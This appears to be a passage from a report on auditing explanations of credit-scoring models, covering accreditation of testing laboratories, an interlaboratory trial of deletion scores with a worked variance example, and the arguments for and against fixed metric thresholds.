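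The auditor should publish its reasoning as well as its verdict. It may accept a lender's conclusion but find the evidence for it poor, and a certificate that said only "pass" would not show this.

A drawback of voluntary access is that the provider can limit what the auditor sees and publishes. Explanation audits may need less secrecy than reviews of a developer's risk reports, since a deletion score reveals little about a model's weights. But an authority or judge should weigh the claim of secrecy, as in the Court of Justice's approach, instead of leaving the provider to decide what to withhold.

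### Accreditation and comparison between laboratories

To accredit a laboratory, a national accreditation body examines whether it is impartial and can carry out a particular test competently, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory has to show that it has validated its methods and knows how uncertain its results are, but not that the test measures the right thing. For example, an accredited laboratory could calculate deletion scores correctly for an applicant who needed to know something else.

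One way to check competence is an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same item. A trial for the deletion score could work like this:

1. An organiser that does not sell audits sends every laboratory the same models, inputs and explanations. They include the credit formula, for which the right score is known, and a small trained network.
2. The organiser also includes a random explanation and sends one explanation twice under different names.
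3. Each laboratory writes its own software from the written protocol, so that the laboratories don't share a toolkit's mistakes, and runs every test three times.
4. The organiser compares the spread of results within laboratories with the spread between them.
5. The laboratories trace the differences, correct the protocol and repeat the trial on new items.

The fourth step uses a standard formula:

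total variance = variance within laboratories + variance between laboratories

Suppose six laboratories each test the leave-one-out explanation, (4, 0, 0, 0), three times. The protocol does not say how to order the three tied features, and each laboratory's software uses a different order. Two laboratories get 0.371 every time, and four get 0.457 every time. The variance within laboratories is zero, so each looks perfectly precise, but the standard deviation between them is 0.044. If the law required a score of at most 0.45, four laboratories would fail the explanation and two would pass it.

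Once the protocol requires averaging over all orders of tied features, all six report 0.429. A trial can find this kind of omission before an applicant or lender has to argue about it in court. The Evaluation Card could then record the corrected procedure.

### The dispute over thresholds

The main argument for a fixed pass mark is that, without one, the provider decides what counts as good enough, and an applicant who shows that an explanation scored badly has not shown that it broke any rule. A common standard would also let supervisors treat lenders alike. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that the lack of reliable metrics makes it hard to show compliance with laws such as the AI Act, and calls for benchmarks designed for sectors such as finance.

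Seth and Sankarapu also warn that evaluators and developers can manipulate existing metrics, and they call for metrics that resist this. Their argument supports common standards in the long run, but gives little support for a pass mark based on today's metrics.

One objection to such a pass mark is that the same score can mean different things for different people. Suppose a regulator required a deletion score of at most 0.4. The best possible ranking for the usual applicant scores 0.371 and passes, but the best possible ranking for an applicant whose income records are both 3 scores 0.462, so no explanation could pass for that applicant.

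Providers could also meet a metric's threshold while defeating its purpose. If a rule required comprehensiveness of at least 90% of the original score, a notice that named repayment history and the employer's income record would fail, with 4 points out of 7. A notice that named all four fields would pass, with 7 out of 7, but give the applicant no useful information. Limiting the number of reasons would prevent this, but providers would look for other loopholes. Keeping the test cases secret would not help much, because a method tuned to a metric will usually score well on new cases too.

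Without a threshold, a provider can also game the evaluation by choosing the metric and settings that favor it. Regulators could limit this now without setting a universal threshold. They could fix the procedure in advance, require providers to report the scores of random rankings alongside their own, and reject any method that does not clearly beat the random rankings over a large sample of applicants. This test would work for models with different scales, and a lender could hardly defend an explanation that does no better than chance.

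That minimum would not catch every misleading notice. Leave-one-out did much better than random rankings on the five invented applicants, so it would probably pass, even though it gives income no credit when the two records match. To catch that omission, an auditor has to test what the notice claims about income. Regulators would have good grounds for a stricter pass mark once independent laboratories get the same scores and once studies with applicants show that higher scores go with more useful notices.
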